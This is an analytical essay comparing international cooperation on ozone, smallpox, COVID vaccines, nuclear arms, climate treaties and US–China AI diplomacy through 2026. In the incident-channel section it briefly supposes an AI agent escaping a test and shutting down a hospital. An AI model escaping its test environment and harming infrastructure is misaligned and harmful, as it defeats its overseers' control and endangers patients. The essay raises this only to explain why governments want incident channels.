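In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and poorer countries got ten more years. In 1990 the treaty's members decided to phase CFCs out completely. They have since cut their use of ozone-destroying chemicals by about 99 per cent, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

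The United States had no reason to free ride, because it would have gained even by acting alone. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting American CFCs under the Montreal Protocol would cost $21 billion. If no other country joined in, Americans would gain $1,373 billion, mostly because fewer of them would die of skin cancer over more than a century. If other countries cut too, Americans would gain $3,575 billion. Even if the agency had overstated the benefits by a factor of sixty, acting alone would have paid.

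Substitutes kept down the cost of phasing out CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted regulation for years, but in 1986 it supported international limits. It could expect to sell the replacements, and a treaty would stop foreign companies from undercutting it with CFCs. Some electronics firms found that they could save money by cleaning circuit boards with water or not cleaning them at all. European producers stood to lose more from reduced exports, and at first their governments wanted only to cap production.

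Members also had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would therefore lose export markets. China and India held back at first, but joined soon after rich members set up a fund in 1990 to pay for the switch away from CFCs in poorer countries.

Cheating was fairly easy to detect. In 2018 scientists noticed that the amount of one banned CFC in the air was falling more slowly than expected. A year later they traced much of the extra gas to eastern China, and emissions then dropped sharply.

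The ozone treaty is the best evidence for the third position, but the reasons it is such good evidence also make it a poor guide to climate change. On the EPA's figures, the United States would have gained 65 times what it spent on cutting CFCs, even if it had acted alone. On the conventional estimate of climate damage, it gets back only about a quarter of what it spends on an average cut in emissions. A few dozen companies made CFCs, whereas fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. The treaty is an even weaker guide to AI, because refrigerators work just as well without CFCs, while a government that wants superintelligence in order to dominate its rivals has no harmless substitute for it.

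### Smallpox and COVID-19

Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate it, and the Soviet Union later donated well over a billion doses of vaccine. An American, Donald Henderson, led the main campaign from 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

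Rich countries had already got rid of smallpox at home, but they had to keep vaccinating because a traveller could bring it back. Vaccination cost the United States about $150 million a year in the late 1960s. The whole eradication campaign cost about $300 million, of which foreign donors paid roughly a third. Eradication would save every country money without giving either superpower an advantage over the other. Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate, because it infected only humans, nearly every patient had a visible rash, and a single cheap vaccination gave years of protection.

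The campaign did not make the Soviet government put humanity first in other matters. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, the government went on to produce smallpox by the tonne as a weapon.

Governments secured COVID-19 vaccines for their own citizens first. By November 2020, high-income countries, with 14 per cent of the world's people, accounted for just over half of the doses that governments had ordered in advance. Canada had ordered enough for several times its population. In January 2021 the head of WHO said that 49 richer countries had administered 39 million doses, while one of the poorest had administered 25 doses. India, a major supplier to poor countries, restricted exports that spring when its own cases surged.

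A modelling study in *Nature Medicine* later estimated that sharing vaccines according to need would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. Economists working for the International Chamber of Commerce had warned that leaving poor countries unvaccinated could cost the world up to $9.2 trillion, with rich countries bearing as much as half. If they were right, rich countries would have gained by sharing more. But a health minister would have had to send doses abroad while voters were dying at home, for an uncertain benefit shared with everyone. Countries that helped vaccinate foreigners against smallpox had not faced that choice, because there was enough vaccine for everyone.

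WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 to handle the next pandemic better. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a fifth of their vaccines, medicines and tests, and would donate at least half of that. But governments still had to negotiate an annex setting out the details before any country could sign, and the agreement binds no country until 60 have ratified it. The text also denies WHO any power to order lockdowns or change national laws. The United States, where several of the leading vaccines came from, withdrew from the talks in January 2025 and has since left WHO.

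The agreement therefore requires the most from governments when they have the strongest reasons to break it, and realists would expect them to break it.

### Sears on why great powers fail

Nathan Sears, whose framework of existential security would put humanity first, also studied why governments so rarely do so. He looked at ten attempts to have states treat a danger as a threat to all humanity. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that applies his work to AI, lists them and counts four as at least partial successes:

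- **Partial successes:** the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons.
- **Failures:** international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI.

Sears counted an attempt as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the issue had warned of the danger and proposed a solution, but states did too little to make humanity safe. His dissertation, whose abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, examines three cases closely: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014.

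No world government can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so Sears thought the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. In each case he found two competing accounts of the danger, one in which the technology threatens everyone and states must restrain themselves together, and another in which the nation must stay ahead of a rival that threatens it. Which account prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, how interested and influential domestic groups are, and what leaders believe about the threat. Attempts at joint restraint fail when states fear their rivals more than the common danger.

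The ozone and smallpox campaigns fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that states did not have to overcome fear of a rival. No state would have gained a military advantage by continuing to use CFCs. The way leaders talk about a danger may affect what they do, but it may also reflect what they stand to lose. Lewis-Jones, who supports existential security, concedes that it will succeed only if states see it as part of their own national security.

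Vaccine hoarding is harder to explain by costs and benefits alone if the economists were right that sharing would have benefited the countries that hoarded. Leaders' beliefs and domestic pressure, both of which Sears included, help explain it.

*Against Aschenbrenner* warns that presenting superintelligence as a matter of American survival could create a race even if no real competitor exists. The Baruch talks offer some support for this, since each government's distrust confirmed the other's. But Stalin wanted a bomb whatever American officials said about humanity, so different American rhetoric would probably not have prevented an arms race.

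Other scholars add that a danger becomes harder to remove with time. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears to explain why states still have nuclear weapons. According to its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, people at first disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity, and by the time they agreed, armies and alliances depended on it. Nuclear deterrence may also make major wars rarer while making the next one far worse, so people alive today get most of the benefit and later generations bear much of the risk. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* suggests that states also fail to act because officials come to regard nuclear weapons and climate change as things humanity can live with indefinitely.

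### What separates the successes from the failures

The table compares the cases on four conditions. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Case | Cost to the main powers | States that had to take part | Ease of checking | Military advantage given up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of atomic energy, 1946 | High | Mainly two | Hard | Very large | Failed |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Low | Three at first | Easy | Small | Largely succeeded |
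| Non-proliferation, 1968 | Low | Nearly all | Moderate | None for the nuclear powers | Mostly succeeded |
| US–Russian arms limits, 1972–2026 | Low | Two | Moderate | Small | Succeeded, then lapsed |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Low | Nearly all | Very hard | Small | Soviet Union cheated |
| Ozone, 1987 | Low | All large producers and users | Easy | None | Succeeded |
| Smallpox, 1967–1980 | Very low | Every infected country | Easy | None | Succeeded |
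| Vaccine sharing, 2020–2021 | High | Rich countries and producers | Easy | None | Mostly failed |

The number of states seems to matter least. Dozens of poor countries, some of them at war, got rid of smallpox, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946. Military advantage matters a great deal. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention banning them, when its nuclear arsenal left it little use for them. But vaccine sharing failed even though no military advantage was at stake, because the burden fell on voters at once. Checking compliance also matters. The convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

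Climate change resembles the ozone problem in that states can check much of what others emit and lose little military power by cutting emissions, but the cuts cost far more. AI looks more like atomic energy in 1946. Only a few states would need to agree at first, but each might have to give up what it sees as a decisive weapon, and none can yet reliably check what the others are doing.

### How much the record can show

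Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of four conditions, especially when several of the conditions tend to occur together. Historians also know how each case ended, which can lead them to describe the successes as cheaper and easier than they seemed at the time. In 1986, for example, many companies insisted that replacing CFCs would be ruinous.

Even the results are open to dispute. In *Nathan Sears*, Belfield asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, given the Soviet cheating. He also suggests adding to the successes the limits on missile defences that the superpowers accepted in 1972, though the United States withdrew from them thirty years later. Sears lists only four successes, so changing one or two matters a lot.

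A more basic problem is that nobody can observe a failure that ended in extinction. If nuclear war had since killed everyone in 30 of 100 worlds that were like ours in 1949, historians would exist only in the other 70, and all of them would report that humanity had survived the nuclear age.

Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of nuclear war between great powers had been 1 per cent every year, there would still have been a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one in the 77 years since the first Soviet nuclear test. At 3 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 10 per cent.

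We can learn more from near misses, because people survive to describe them. In October 1962 American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine near Cuba without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

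## What states have done about climate change and AI

Governments have negotiated about climate change for 35 years and about advanced AI for three. How they have handled these two dangers tests the three positions more directly than how they handled smallpox or the atomic bomb. But their record is easy to misread, because a government gives up almost nothing by signing a declaration. What it pays, gives up or refuses to sell is better evidence of its priorities.

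### How climate targets became voluntary

In the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, almost every state agreed to keep greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Few treaties have an aim closer to putting humanity first, but the obligations were much weaker. Rich countries would try to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and President George H. W. Bush made sure this target was not binding.

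The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average, by 2008–2012. Poorer countries, including China, had no targets. Five months earlier the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound the United States without also binding developing countries. President Clinton signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

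Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall in the next round, plus a 30 per cent penalty. But nobody could force it to accept a target for that round or to stay in the treaty. Canada left in 2011, when its government estimated that staying would mean buying 14 billion Canadian dollars' worth of emission credits. Japan and Russia stayed but refused new targets.

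Igor Shishlov and two colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part in the first round of the Kyoto Protocol met their targets, nine of them only by buying credits. This was partly luck, since Soviet industry had collapsed after 1990 and the financial crisis of 2008 cut emissions elsewhere. Meanwhile, China's emissions almost tripled between 1997 and 2012.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government writes its own pledge, submits a new one every five years and reports on its progress. Governments are legally required to take these steps but not to meet their targets, and the committee that reviews compliance may not punish anyone. On the last day of the talks, American lawyers noticed that under the draft text rich countries "shall" cut emissions across their whole economies. That word would have created a legal duty requiring the Senate's approval, which President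 Obama could not get. The French hosts changed it to "should" and had the change read out among the technical corrections.

Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement because it made a concession to national interest by keeping pledges voluntary. China and India had refused binding limits for two decades, but they signed a treaty that let them set their own. As a result, a government could meet all its obligations under the agreement while planning to do only what suited it.

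### How much of the improvement came from Paris

In December 2015 the Climate Action Tracker projected 3.6°C of warming by 2100 under the policies then in force, and 2.7°C if every government kept the pledge it had brought to Paris. It now projects 2.7°C under current policies and 2.6°C if governments keep their current pledges. Current policies would thus limit warming to the level expected from the 2015 pledges, but the pledges have hardly improved, although the Paris Agreement asks countries to make each one stronger than the last. The projection is much lower only if countries also meet their long-term net-zero targets, which few had in 2015.

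Cheap technology probably explains most of the 0.9°C fall in projected warming under current policies. In 2023 the International Energy Agency's forecast of emissions in 2030 was 7.5 billion tonnes lower than the one it had made before the Paris Agreement. Faster growth of solar power, wind power and electric cars accounted for about 6 billion tonnes of the difference, or 80 per cent. If projected warming fell in the same proportion, those three technologies would account for about 0.7°C of the reduction.

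This sum can't separate the effects of technology from those of policy, because governments paid to make the technology cheap. Germany began guaranteeing high prices for solar electricity in 2000, and Chinese local governments and state banks later financed enormous panel factories. Neither country was carrying out the Paris Agreement, and panel prices had already fallen by roughly three-quarters in the six years before it. The treaty may have sped up what followed by giving ministers a deadline and investors some confidence that demand would last. Nobody has a good estimate of the treaty's effect, but it was probably smaller than the effect of cheap panels.

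China shows why a state's promises can overstate or understate what it will do. In 2020 it promised to have 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power by 2030, and it passed that figure in 2024. Its pledge for 2035 is to cut emissions by only 7 to 10 per cent from their peak. Kate Logan of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by Down To Earth, sees a growing emphasis on trade and investment in clean technology in China's approach to the latest climate talks. Because China sells most of the world's solar panels, it has good reason to install them but little reason to let other countries hold it to an emissions target.

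### The American withdrawal

President Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in November 2020, President Biden rejoined three months later, and Trump left again in January 2026. That month Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention, which no country had left before. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate would have to approve the convention again.

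UNEP estimated in 2025 that the American reversal would add about 0.1°C to warming by 2100. The increase is small because the United States produces only about an eighth of the world's emissions and its solar and wind power keep growing for commercial reasons.

No other country had left the Paris Agreement when the American withdrawal took effect, although in a repeated prisoner's dilemma the others should punish a defector by cutting their own emissions less or by leaving too. Other governments may care about the climate for its own sake. Alternatively, most may have pledged only what they wanted to do anyway, and so had nothing to gain by retaliating. The second explanation fits Barrett's theory of treaties.

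### The failure at Antalya

The 31st UN climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026, two days late and without an overarching agreement. The United States was absent. The members of the 1992 UN climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, and any determined group of countries can block a text.

The final draft of the proposed "Antalya Pact" reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and called for deep and rapid emissions cuts. It also set goals of having electricity supply 35 per cent of the energy people use by 2035 and of capturing billions of tonnes of carbon. But it did not mention moving away from fossil fuels, which governments had agreed to do at the 2023 climate conference in Dubai. The European Union refused to endorse the draft. Down To Earth reports that the EU objected to the missing commitment on fossil fuels, the risk of going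 back on earlier pledges, and an emphasis on carbon capture that might make it seem a substitute for cutting emissions.

The main opposition to naming fossil fuels came from the Arab group, which includes Saudi Arabia. According to Hürriyet Daily News, officials from the Turkish presidency offered the EU and the Arab group three compromise texts. The officials say Saudi Arabia eventually accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, but the EU then objected over trade. The presidency has an interest in spreading the blame, but a dispute over trade is plausible because many exporters resent the EU's carbon border charge.

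On either account, both blocs took positions that suited their economies. Saudi Arabia depends on selling oil, while the EU imports most of its oil and gas and would be safer if it didn't need them. But only the EU's interest happens to coincide with humanity's on this point.

Countries at the conference also disagreed about money. The draft text estimated developing countries' needs at $455–584 billion a year. It repeated an ambition to triple the money for adapting to climate change by 2035 but gave no baseline, so the intended amount was unclear. Climate Action Network, a coalition of campaign groups, accused rich countries of obstructing progress on finance and, like the EU, urged governments to reject the text.

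Delegates still agreed on 36 agenda items, including rules for carbon markets, a three-year extension of work on helping workers through the transition, and further talks on what rich countries owe. These decisions mostly keep institutions running. The conference also reviewed the fund that compensates poor countries for climate damage. The fund had received 176 requests totaling about $2.8 billion, while rich countries had pledged less than $1 billion by the end of 2025.

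### AI declarations since Bletchley

In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and declared that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration required nothing of its signatories, though it led to an international scientific report on AI safety and encouraged several governments to found institutes that test AI systems.

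| Summit | Main result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on catastrophic risk | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers agree to work on thresholds for severe risks | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary declaration, largely on spreading AI's benefits | Signed | Signed |

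In Seoul, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not keep its risks below a limit they would set themselves. As with states under the Paris climate agreement, the companies chose their own limits and faced no penalty for exceeding them. By the Paris AI summit, the focus had moved away from safety. The American vice president, J. D. Vance, told the audience that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Soon afterward, Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI safety institute, and the United States replaced it with "standards and innovation" in the name of its own.

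The United Nations has moved slowly toward international cooperation on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both are only advisory, but the United States still objected. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. China supports the UN's work and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, which would also increase China's influence over the rules.

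The only binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence and lets governments exempt what they do to protect national security, although an AI race would be most dangerous in these two areas.

### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have done more through direct talks with each other than through the summits. Their officials first held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House now uses that phrase for AI in general, as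 Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, so the name does not mean that the two countries are discussing limits on superintelligence. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), calls it a dialogue on AI.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the first session took place within a round of trade consultations shortly before the summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Tying the talks to trade negotiations gives them powerful sponsors who meet often, but it also means that a quarrel over tariffs or minerals could end them.

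On 10 November Bessent said he wanted the next session to get the United States and China comparing methods of testing advanced models before release, discussing how to keep human judgement in command, and alerting each other directly to serious incidents. In the same speech, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he warned against "illusions about the differences" between the countries. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

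It is unclear whether the promised November session took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave the date as 27 November, and on the 24th Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month. Neither government seems to have announced a result since. The dialogue's known result so far is an agreement to keep talking and to build a channel.

### What an incident channel would do

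The channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an AI agent from a Chinese company escaped from a test and shut down an American hospital, Washington might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese state and retaliate. A quick message from Beijing that it was an accident could prevent that.

But neither government has said what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to tell each other. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal shows why the first step matters. OpenAI did not discover the breach for 54 days, and governments cannot use a hotline to share news of an incident that the company does not know about.

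The message also has to be believable. A state that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so the Americans would want logs or details of the system involved. Sending those would reveal something about what Chinese AI can do. The version of the channel that requires the least disclosure is therefore the least useful in a crisis.

Two rival governments can agree to a hotline and still train AI as fast as before, and even a government intent on winning the AI race would want to avoid an accidental war. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that either is willing to give something up. Suppose an observer puts the chance that a government would accept real limits on AI at 30 per cent. If a willing government would agree to a hotline 95 per cent of the time and an unwilling one 90 per cent of the time, the agreement should raise the estimate only to 31 per cent. Suppose instead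 that the government delayed a powerful system for six months at its rival's request. If a willing government would do that 50 per cent of the time and an unwilling one 5 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise to 81 per cent.

The Cold War hotline is a fair comparison. Washington and Moscow set it up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, then built tens of thousands more warheads. They also signed the partial test ban that August and agreed to limits on their arsenals nine years later. An agreement that requires little of either side can precede a more demanding one, but it gives little sign of whether one will follow. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries will allow.

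### The understanding at Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but the account does not mention the military.

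The understanding is broader than its predecessor but much vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put that agreement in writing, and it is clear what counts as a nuclear launch. The newer understanding covers "military decisions", which could mean anything from starting a war to choosing which drone to shoot down. It is also unclear whether an officer would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

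Unlike the incident channel, this rule could put an army at a disadvantage, because waiting for a person to approve each shot makes it slower than an army that does not wait. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI partly to decide faster than its enemies. He also fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. That would meet the understanding's requirement that a human be involved, even though the human would no longer be making the decisions.

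TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Until they do, it is only a statement of attitude, though still a useful one, because officers in both countries can quote it when somebody proposes to automate too much. Checking compliance would be harder than counting warheads, since a missile looks the same from outside whether a person or a program launched it.

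### What neither government will give up

In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" or anything else that would stifle superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good", though he added that it has some bad elements and that "we have to be careful". In June, his Treasury secretary had named a Chinese lead in AI as the main danger (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

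China's position on slowing down AI is harder to establish. According to Mint, Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and described this as China's position too. The Chinese accounts of the September and November meetings cover risks, benefits and human control, with no acceptance or rejection of a slowdown. China has not publicly offered to slow down, and Bessent has defended American policy by saying that China never would.

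The trade in computer chips is the clearest evidence of states' priorities. Since October 2022 the United States has barred China from buying the most advanced AI chips. On 16 November 2026, three days before the friendly meeting in Shenzhen, it also restricted remote access to such chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chinese companies had been renting time on them in South-East Asian data centres to train their models, the Associated Press explains in WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. China called the move "economic coercion". Its commerce ministry says in Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* that the rules are meant to hold back Chinese AI, and that the US Treasury has sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups without evidence.

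These controls are expensive for the country that imposes them. In a single quarter of 2025, restrictions on one type of chip cost Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, $4.5 billion. The United States has been willing to lose money to stay ahead of China in AI, but not yet to accept delays to make AI safer. A realist would expect this from a state that cares about relative gains.

But American policy is less consistent than a realist would expect. In December 2025, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not the company's newest, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Bessent says the Chinese have ordered few H200s because they want to build their own chips.

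A later agreement on AI could be harder if China no longer needs foreign chips. The American government can track Nvidia's sales, but it would know much less about chips that Chinese factories made and Chinese companies bought, so inspections would have to be more intrusive.

### How the three positions have fared

Governments can ignore the advice to put humanity first without showing that it is wrong. But its supporters also hope to change what governments do. They have had some success with the wording of international agreements, but less with money. Small island states got the 1.5°C goal into the Paris Agreement although no great power had asked for it, and the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted $116 billion in climate finance for developing countries in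 2022. That was about 0.2 per cent of rich countries' combined income, and most of the public share was loans.

Realists can cite the American withdrawals, the deadlock at Antalya and the chip controls as evidence for their view. They were also right that states would cooperate more easily on economic matters than on military ones. This holds even allowing for how new AI diplomacy is. Governments were negotiating a climate treaty within three years of the 1988 Toronto conference, where scientists and officials called for large emissions cuts. Three years after Bletchley, nobody is negotiating a treaty to limit advanced AI.

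The theory that states base their climate policy mainly on what other states do explains less well what happened after the United States left the Paris Agreement. If the theory were right, the largest economy's withdrawal should have led other states to abandon their commitments, but the agreement did not collapse. The theory also has trouble explaining American climate policy, which has changed direction with each of the last three changes of president.

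The third position, that national interest already calls for restraint, has best predicted how states act on climate change. It implies that states will cut emissions where doing so benefits them and stop where it doesn't, which describes the spread of solar power and the quarrel over oil quite well. The result is projected warming of 2.7°C instead of 3.6°C, a great improvement but still well above what governments promised.

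There is little evidence for the same position on AI. Its defenders can answer that leaders do not yet believe in the danger, and Trump's remarks support this. But if every failure to hold back counts as a leader's mistake about the national interest, no conduct could count against the theory. A fair test would require a leader who was convinced of the danger and had a reliable way to check on rivals. Xi has called for human control of AI at both recent meetings, but his public statements do not show whether he would slow down if he could be sure the Americans had too.
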